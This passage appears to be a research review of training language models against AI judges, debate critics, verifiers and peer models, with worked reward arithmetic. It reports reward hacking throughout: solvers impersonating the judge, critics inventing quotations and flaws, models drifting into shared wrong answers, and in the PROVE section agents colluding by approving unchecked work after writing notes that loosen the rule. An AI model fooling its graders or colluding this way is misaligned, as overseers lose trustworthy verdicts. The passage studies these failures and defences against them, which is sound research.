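Training on this task could work without a judge. Yue and Vance took 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and, where at least 20 agreed, rewarded that answer. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, and the models refused only about a tenth of the questions about capitals of former states that they could answer. The method did worse in the one combination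 where the model was often confidently wrong. Choosing a good cut-off there required some questions with known answers.

An answer key can have blind spots too. On one dataset, the key compared answers with short reference strings and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that were right according to a separate audit. After training with that key, Llama answered "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and scored slightly worse than before.

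Yue and Vance found that rewarded errors stay with their question, whereas Zhou's model became more convincing on problems it had not trained on. The tasks probably explain the difference. A wrong date or name applies to one question, while a way of laying out a solution can be used on any problem. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer did carry over, because a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. Kuba and colleagues' solver similarly learned a form, answering most requests with Python code.

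The tasks involved recalling facts in a few words, and the training limited how far the models could move from their starting point. No one has yet tested whether a judge's uncertainty spreads in the same way through long chains of reasoning.

### Which findings apply to a rival

A rival that grades answers without a key is in the same position as these judges. Choosing a rival from another model family would help less than Beliaev's argument about different blind spots suggests, because the answers that fooled one judge often fooled the others. Two models that get different problems wrong can still accept the same plausible mistakes when they grade.

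A rival that learns during the game may do better or worse than the frozen judges. If accepting more answers increases its reward, it can drift towards accepting everything, as Dash and colleagues' model did. Rewarding it for catching real errors requires something outside the game to establish which errors are real. Commit-first judging could provide that check, but the two models in a training game are usually about equally strong. With a rival that solved 46% of the problems, as Agon's trained drafter did, the method would guarantee only that the rival accepts no more than 54% of wrong answers.

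The drift that Zhou found cannot occur in Agon, SPIRAL or GameSmith, because neither player ever gives a verdict that the other could influence.

Anchoring is the one finding that might still apply. Agon's challenger reads its rival's derivation before solving the problem, much as Zhou's judge read an answer before grading it. Beliaev's instruction to solve the problem independently may not prevent anchoring, since a similar one did little for Zhou's judge. But unlike the judge in Zhou's original set-up, the challenger is rewarded for being right. It earns no correctness reward if it follows a wrong draft to a wrong answer, so training discourages it from trusting drafts too readily.

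## Whether an opponent that argues back keeps the judge honest

A judge that hears only one side hears no objection to a convincing wrong answer. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which a second model argues against the first. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, explain the idea with a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is quick. When two players take turns making and attacking claims, a judge can in theory settle much harder questions than it could alone. If both play perfectly, the player who proposes an answer wins exactly when the answer is right.

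This guarantee assumes that the judge never errs and that the players already know how it decides. In training, they have to learn this from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two opposed players can never learn the right answers, although two cooperating players can after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that, for any number d above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. If the learner is instead shown the answer in each round, and k of those answers are wrong, it makes at most about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly than k.

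These are worst cases, so experiments are needed to find out how debate works with language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first trained debaters that helped a judge decide more accurately, after earlier attempts had failed. That result doesn't show whether the solver itself gets better.

### What a critic changes

In debate training, the judge reads a solver's solution and a critic's case against it, and its votes decide how the two players share the reward. Kenton and colleagues ask for eight independent votes, so if six favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the judge nor the other player sees a player's private reasoning.

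After training, Kenton and colleagues use only the solver's first answer and discard everything the critic writes. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the solver ends up writing better solutions.

GRPO's arithmetic shows when a critic improves the solver's training. Suppose a solver writes one right answer, one polished wrong answer and two obviously wrong ones. The table gives each answer's share of the votes, in that order, and the resulting advantages.

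| Critic | Shares of votes | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Exposes the error in the polished answer | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Costs every answer two votes by blustering | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Wins every vote | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |

When answers are scored relative to one another, a critic that exposes the error produces the same advantages as an answer key. Bluster that lowers every answer's score equally cancels out, so the solver learns what it would have learned without a critic. If the critic wins every vote, the solver learns nothing. Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary training algorithm, so these results apply to their experiment only if that algorithm also uses relative scoring.

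### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run, where they also used them for training.

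They measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the key. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It equals 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Here are three imaginary judges, each grading 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

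| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 60 | 6 | 66 | 0.64 |
| Fooled by the solver | 68 | 24 | 92 | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.33 |

The coefficient falls when either player fools the judge. Zhou tracked the false-positive rate, which would make a judge fooled by the critic look perfect because that judge accepts no wrong answers.

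Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and held up as training continued. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the key (2.1 of 4.7 points).

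Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and could stop at the right moment only by luck.

The evidence that debate has the higher peak is decent but not overwhelming. The researchers pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, although the runs differed in word limit or prompt. They trained on the key only once. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking.

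Without a critic, the solver learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its outputs contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge or an opponent, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

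The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of votes. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward when the solver lost. A second prompt, which told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

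Training also overrode a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver's accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently easier than defending a deliberate mistake, at least until the solver learned to fool the judge.

To see whether the solver and critic were still improving, the researchers matched versions of them from slightly different points in training. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies.

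### What did not work

The solver hacked the judge faster than in the ordinary version when the judge saw two solutions and was asked which was better. A correct solution could expose the errors in a wrong one, but the solver still won because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps also failed, as accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

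Kenton and colleagues also found that the ability to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward came from the answer key, the model earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a lot with the key but only a little with the judge. As with Zhou's model, a trick that fools the judge on some problems may work on most others, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

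### Critics exploit the judge too

The main results come from critics with word limits. In preliminary runs without limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, but left its private reasoning unrestricted.

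Even short critiques used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution for a catastrophic flaw. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its critique to the solution, while the solver must write something that survives any critique. The critic also earns the same reward for an invented flaw as for a real one if the judge believes it. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

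The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Most of its valid criticisms caught copying mistakes rather than faults in the mathematics. The judge was easily swayed, and its MCC held up much less well than the ordinary judge's.

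Letting the solver reply to the critic helped this weak judge. The judge's MCC was more stable, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the ordinary judge. But the solver's replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic. Replies did not help when the judge was stronger.

A critic can correctly identify whether a solution is right and still fail to persuade the judge. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

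Human judges are also vulnerable to manipulative arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate which suspect was guilty in detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that might anchor the reader. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the rewriting shifted their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The effects of the individual techniques were too uncertain to establish. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so the average shift applies to manipulation selected for its effect on models rather than to typical debates.

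### Why experiments disagree

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and did so more as training went on. Both can happen under GRPO, because if spurious criticisms lose right and wrong answers similar numbers of votes, the judge's verdicts become less accurate but the ranking of the solver's answers stays the same.

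The models in the two experiments also had different amounts of room to improve. The model in the Wells experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems it was given and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. With few real errors left to find, a critic has more to gain from inventing errors. The Google DeepMind problems were harder, so both roles could still increase their reward by getting better at mathematics.

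Whether a critic helps a judge also depends on how the two compare. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. The solver wrote an answer and argued for it, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge's score was macro-F1, which averages its performance on right answers and on wrong answers, so it could not score well by accepting every answer.

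Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. The gains came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, and its false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and it summarised the disagreement instead of settling it. Because the critic's lack of an accuracy advantage and the judge's reduced checking occurred together in both pairings, the five pairings cannot show which matters more.

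This result helps explain the weak judge in the Google DeepMind experiment, because a judge that cannot check a quotation or repeat a calculation has to rely on tone and confidence. The result also implies a limit on what debate can do in a training game between equals, where the critic may have no advantage over the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar divide between people and models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about little-known technologies. People answered correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, but did not improve after questioning a single model that argued for one answer. Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that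 could be chance. The people had much more room to improve because the researchers deliberately included many who held a mistaken general belief about the topic.

### Whether the critic has to learn

If competition itself protects the judge, a critic that improves alongside the solver should work better than a fixed one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with best-of-N sampling, which imitates some of the effects of training without changing a model's parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every solution-critique pair. To imitate a better critic, the group selected the critiques that lowered each solution's score most. To imitate a better solver, it selected the solutions that scored highest against those critiques.

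The amount of selection is adjustable. If the researchers draw n of the N solutions at random, with replacement, and keep the one the judge likes best, the probability of choosing the solution ranked r from the bottom is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw.

On programming problems, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised the solutions' win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting stronger critiques then made almost no difference to accuracy, as was also the case on visual puzzles and formal proofs. Letting the solver reply helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

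Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that training the critic together with the solver is essential, because critics that did not learn did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found learning critics more effective than fixed ones for factual writing and code.

Best-of-N sampling may miss why a stronger critic would matter, because it selects among texts the model already writes for each problem and can't produce a trick that spreads across thousands of problems. Reinforcement learning can, and a solver that trains long enough against a fixed critic may learn what that critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and adds that its 28 problems may have been too easy, or its selection too mild, for a stronger critic to matter. Its null result shows that much of debate's benefit can come from having any critic at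 all, but it is weaker evidence about long training.

Sometimes neither player learns much. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a version of debate designed to stop a player from hiding an error inside a claim that is too hard to refute. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a stronger model can check the remaining claim directly.

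The estimator's loss on each claim is (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Answering 0.5 every time therefore gives a loss of 0.25 per claim, whether the claims are true or false. In a sample debate after training, the estimator's answers were close to 0.5 throughout. Its accuracy stayed around 60% during training with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed from its starting point.

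Guan and Hou describe the players as exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into uninformative play, but their measurements mostly show models that failed to learn. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. The experiment shows that good incentives in theory do not guarantee learning in practice, but not that a prover able to learn would cheat.

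### Paying the critic only for real errors

A critic has no reason to bluff if something other than the judge confirms the flaws it reports. In *RLAC*, the critic names one requirement that it expects an answer to fail, such as a test case for a program, and an outside validator checks whether the answer meets it. The critic earns a reward if the answer fails, and the solver earns one if it passes.

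The validator needs to check only one requirement per answer instead of a complete list. The critic has to find the answer's weakest point, which is what debate was supposed to make it do. This method works only when a program or another trusted source can confirm the failure, so it suits code and factual claims better than an essay's argument.

### Training the judge as well

The judges in these debate experiments were frozen, so they could not learn to recognise the debaters' tricks. Prover–verifier games train the judge too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) builds on a version that Kirchner and colleagues introduced for mathematics in 2024. A helpful prover writes solutions meant to convince a small verifier, and a sneaky prover writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier learns from correctness labels to tell the two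 apart, and the sneaky prover gives it practice on the errors most likely to fool it.

The aim is a verifier that is both complete, meaning it accepts the helpful prover's solution whenever the answer is right, and sound, meaning it rejects every solution with a wrong answer, however persuasive. Pursuing this aim reduced accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' work. Their prover solved about 60% of school-level problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called the difference a legibility tax.

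Kim and Lee use separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions, which avoids the accuracy lost when one model is trained to do both. They train a solver on an answer key, then freeze the solver. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky version of the translator sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

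| Model | Accuracy on school-level problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on the key | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the earlier style | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find arguments that worked, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also note that their single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

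*V1* (2026) warns that training a judge can create a new way to cheat when the same model learns to write solutions and to verify them. If the verification training includes pairs of wrong solutions, the model can raise its verification reward by writing empty solutions, which are easy to mark as wrong. Its solutions then get worse even though its verification appears to improve.

A judge also needs something reliable to learn from. Both Kim and Lee and *V1* train their verifiers on known answers, so their methods extend an answer key but don't replace it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tests in a small experiment how much it helps to correct a verifier against true results. A search procedure repeatedly altered programs and kept whichever version the verifier scored highest. When the verifier was frozen, the search found an exploit within about 15 steps, and the programs' true score stalled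 at 0.178. When the researchers corrected the verifier each round, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising after 250 steps. With a verifier that was sound from the start, it reached 0.869. The corrected verifier stopped overrating the programs and instead rated them about 0.1 too low.

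## When models that reward each other drift into shared error

Verifiers in prover–verifier games learn from known answers, but Co-RL rewards each of its two models for matching the other's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a pair ends up right or wrong, then trained several pairs.

### Two models labelling for each other

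A model can also train on its own labels, earning reward for each answer that matches the majority of its answers. If it is right more than half the time on a problem, the majority is usually right, and training makes the right answer more frequent until the model gives no other. If it is right less than half the time, the same process makes it always wrong.

Now let the label come from the other model, and let a and b be the two models' chances of solving the problem. Yang and colleagues proved that

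- if a + b is above 1, both models end up always right;
- if a + b is below 1, both models end up always wrong.

Suppose the first model answers correctly with probability a = 0.9 and the second with probability b = 0.2, and each writes three answers. The first model's majority is right 97% of the time, so it raises the second model's accuracy. The second model's majority is right only 10% of the time, so it lowers the first model's accuracy. GRPO doesn't update a model when its answers are unanimous, which happens 73% of the time for the first model and 52% for the second. The first model's updates are also smaller because 0.9 is closer to 1 than 0.2 is to 0. At the start, the second model therefore improves almost four times as fast as the first declines. Its accuracy passes one half before the first model's falls below one half, and from then on each mostly gives the other correct targets.

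When the two models disagree, the sum is above 1 exactly when the model that favors the right answer is more confident than the one that favors a wrong answer. The more confident model prevails, so the method depends on that model usually being right.

If a and b are both 0.4, each majority is right only 35% of the time, and the models push each other's accuracy to zero. The average reward rises from 0.53 to 1, because two models that always give the same wrong answer always match. A developer who watched only the reward would think the models were steadily improving.

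| Starting chances | Each model labels for itself | Models label for each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | First always right, second always wrong | Both always right |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | First always right, second always wrong | Both always wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Both always wrong | Both always wrong |

Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Co-RL with two models with complementary strengths. One model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half the problems and a 0.2 chance on the other half, and the other model's chances are reversed. Each averages 55%. Co-RL takes both to 100%, while self-labelling leaves each at 50%. Co-RL can also lower accuracy. If the chances were 0.8 and 0.1 instead, it would take both models to zero, and self-labelling would still leave each at 50%.

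The proof treats each problem separately, but in a real model an update on one problem changes the answers to others. It also lumps all wrong answers together. A model that is right 40% of the time and scatters its errors over many answers still gives the right answer more often than any other, so two such models would supply each other with right targets. The danger of drifting into shared error is greatest when both models' errors cluster on the same wrong answer, as they do when the models share a blind spot.

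### Gains in accuracy and a late collapse

Yang and colleagues trained their pairs of models on MATH problems without the answers and tested each model on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. In the fullest version of the setup, the two models came from different families and one read reworded problems.

| Model | Untrained | Own majority as target | Partner's majority as target | Answer key |
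|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL raised the models' scores by 3.0 to 7.9 points. It also beat training with the answer key by 0.4 to 1.9 points, though margins that small could come from differences between runs.

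These are gains in solo accuracy, since each model answered alone. Some of the improvement may come from consistency, because rewarding the majority answer teaches a model to give its most frequent answer more reliably. Wang saw this effect early in training with judges and with an answer key. Yang and colleagues also took a vote over eight answers from each trained model, which removes most of the benefit of consistency. Co-RL still beat self-labelling, by 0.3 to 10.1 points on average over three mathematics benchmarks. That comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it does not show how much of the gain over them came from consistency.

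Self-labelling also became unstable. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed, and Llama-3.1-8B's declined steadily. Wrong majority answers had become training targets, which made those answers more frequent and lowered the share of correct targets. When the same two models labelled for each other, the targets stayed accurate, and both models finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than their self-labelling versions. The two 3-billion-parameter models did not collapse under self-labelling, but they trailed Co-RL for most of training.

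The conditions favoured Co-RL, because the untrained models already solved between 44% and 59% of MATH-500. On problems too hard for people to check, both models would probably be wrong more often, so more problems would fall below the threshold.

### Why it helps for the models to differ

If two models always give the same answers, labelling for each other is the same as self-labelling. Yang and colleagues measured how often the two models' majority answers agreed at the end of training. Pairs that started as copies of one model agreed on 79.8% of problems, and pairs from different families agreed on 68.4%. When one model in a cross-family pair also read reworded problems, agreement fell to 60.4%.

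Across twelve runs (four models in three versions of Co-RL), accuracy gains over self-labelling were larger when the paired models disagreed more at the end of training, with a correlation of 0.88. The runs are not independent, because two models trained together share one agreement figure. Even the most varied pairs averaged only 1.9 points more than self-labelling.

The differences between families existed before training. When each model attempted 500 MATH problems once, exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of problems in pairs from different families, compared with 19% to 25% in pairs from the same family, including a model paired with itself. These are the problems where one model can correct the other.

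However, pairing models from different families does not always reduce shared mistakes. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same wrong answer as a second run of itself on 4.4% of problems. It shared a wrong answer with Llama-3.2-3B on 2.4% of problems and with MiniCPM3-4B on 4.4%, though both are from other families. Majority voting cannot detect shared errors. Developers could measure the rate of shared errors before choosing a pair, but Beliaev did not do this for Agon.

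A model can improve by training with a weaker partner. When Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B trained together, the smaller model rose from 42.1% to 47.8% and the larger from 50.4% to 57.4%. The larger model reached 55.8% when the smaller one only supplied the targets, and 58.2% when paired with Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker but from another family.

### When one role writes the other's problems

Yang and colleagues drew their problems from an existing collection. When one role writes the problems instead, the two roles can also drift towards problems that are easy to agree on. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program prints. The proposer's reward rises as the solver fails more often.

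The researchers varied how the solver earned reward and which problems entered training. The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. Under the agreement reward, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 0.75. A strict gate admitted a problem only if its program ran and gave the same output on two runs. Without the gate, any readable problem entered. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy arithmetic language in which every program has exactly one output, a whole number.

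| Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 14% | 53% |
| Matching the real output | Strict | 71% | 61% |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | Strict | 67% | 60–63% |
| Matching the real output | None | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | None | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the gate, even the real output failed as a reward on Python. The proposer began writing programs whose printed output depended on chance or on how Python displays decimals, so the solver could learn little from being marked right or wrong. Such programs cannot be written in the toy language, where the solver stayed near its starting accuracy.

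The agreement reward failed in both languages. On Python, within about 200 training steps, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Ambiguous problems earned no less reward than clear ones, because the solver could consistently give any answer to them.

The collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues think such a proposer writes cleaner problems, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. Improving one role's reward can therefore speed up the drift if the other role is still rewarded for agreement.

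When the gate let through 5% of the problems that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on new problems barely changed. That accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20%, and under 1% at 40%. Even at 40%, an average that included other kinds of problem was slightly above its starting value, which hid the collapse.

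Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of problems matters more than the reward. But self-labelling collapsed on MATH, where every problem has a definite answer, so a strict gate that checks whether questions are well posed may not always be enough. A model can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly to a well-posed question.

### Approving work that nobody has checked

Models can also reward each other by approving each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game, designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two language-model agents work side by side for ten episodes and remember what happened. In each episode, each agent solves a task with software tools and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after it has received the complete log of the other's tool use. But the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters,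 and a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

After each episode, both agents earn 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was really correct. If the work is correct with probability p, a verdict given without seeing the log earns, on average,

Accept: 10p

Reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting work without checking it earns more points than rejecting it whenever p, the chance that the work is correct, is above one half. In this game the agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. The score comes from a true record of which work was correct, but it still favours collusion because it doesn't depend on whether the agent checked.

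The agents did not plan this. At first they rejected unseen work, as the rule requires, and received feedback that they had judged wrongly. They then wrote private notes loosening the rule, such as "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began to accept. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 wrote such a note before they first accepted unseen work. The agents learned only from the feedback in their memory, and their parameters never changed. Across the study's ten models, both agents accepted without the log in 14% to 85% of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best at its own tasks, colluded in 82%.

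A penalty for accepting faulty work might seem to solve this. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Blind acceptance still pays unless

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty must exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so agents have less reason to check each other as they get better at their tasks.

Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on the evidence:

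| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

A program checks whether the log arrived by searching for its text in the messages. Without a log, rejecting is now the better choice whatever p is, and a correct verdict based on the log earns the most. Only the reward used to update the agents' parameters changed, and they still received the old, misleading feedback during the game.

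On ten sequences of tasks kept out of training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The agents also earned reward for solving their own tasks, which proved necessary. After four updates, agents trained without this reward succeeded on 80.8% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents trained with it, and they colluded in 25.0% of episodes instead of 8.3%.

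When paired with an untrained agent, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0%, so the trained agent did not rely on a cooperative partner. When the researchers allowed messages long enough to include the log, the trained and untrained agents accepted work equally often after seeing it. The trained agent still accepted without a verbatim copy of the log in 33.0% of verdicts, compared with 47.5% for the untrained agent, although more than a third of these acceptances followed a complete log in a slightly different format.

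This is strong evidence that training can remove the behaviour in this game. Luo and colleagues did not test whether it carries over to other kinds of checking. The method also needs something outside the agents to confirm that the evidence arrived, much as *RLAC* needs a validator to confirm a flaw.

### Rewards designed to make honesty pay

Peer prediction is an older idea for eliciting honest reports from people when nobody can check them. It pays a person for a report that helps predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read earns

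log P(the other's answer, after reading) − log P(the other's answer, before reading)

If reading one model's answer raises the expert's probability for the other model's answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the first model earns log 3, or about 1.1. That model earns nothing if the probability stays at 0.2 and loses about 0.7 if the probability falls to 0.1. A model therefore earns nothing for agreeing on something the expert could already predict.

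Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models start from the same beliefs, answering honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately, as long as there are many models and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. In another equilibrium, every model writes the same stock phrase. The expert can then predict every answer in advance, so every model's reward is zero, and no model can help predict the others by changing only its own answer.

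To test the reward, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than a reward from a 7-billion-parameter judge. But the same training had little effect on a model that had not been trained to deceive. The training restored an ability the model already had, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the reward to improve reasoning.

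The scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert was a weak model with half a billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer for itself, so it learns little from an honest answer.

The theorem by Qiu and colleagues covers the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. In one test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single copy told to deceive scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more deceived, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies mostly still scored better, though results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

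Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, start from a method that rewards a model and its judge for agreeing. The judge may earn more by accepting an answer it believes to be wrong, so the two can settle on a shared falsehood. Chen and colleagues use several judges from different models and reward each for a pattern of verdicts across many answers. They divide the answers into two halves and compute, for each pair of judges and each half,

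score = (both accept × both reject) − (only the first accepts × only the second accepts)

Each entry is a number of answers, and the reward is the product of the two halves' scores. Here are some cases with eight answers, where both halves come out the same:

| Two judges' verdicts on each half | Both accept | Both reject | Only first accepts | Only second accepts | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
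| They agree, accepting half the answers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Both accept everything | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their verdicts are unrelated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One judge reverses every verdict | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 | 16 |

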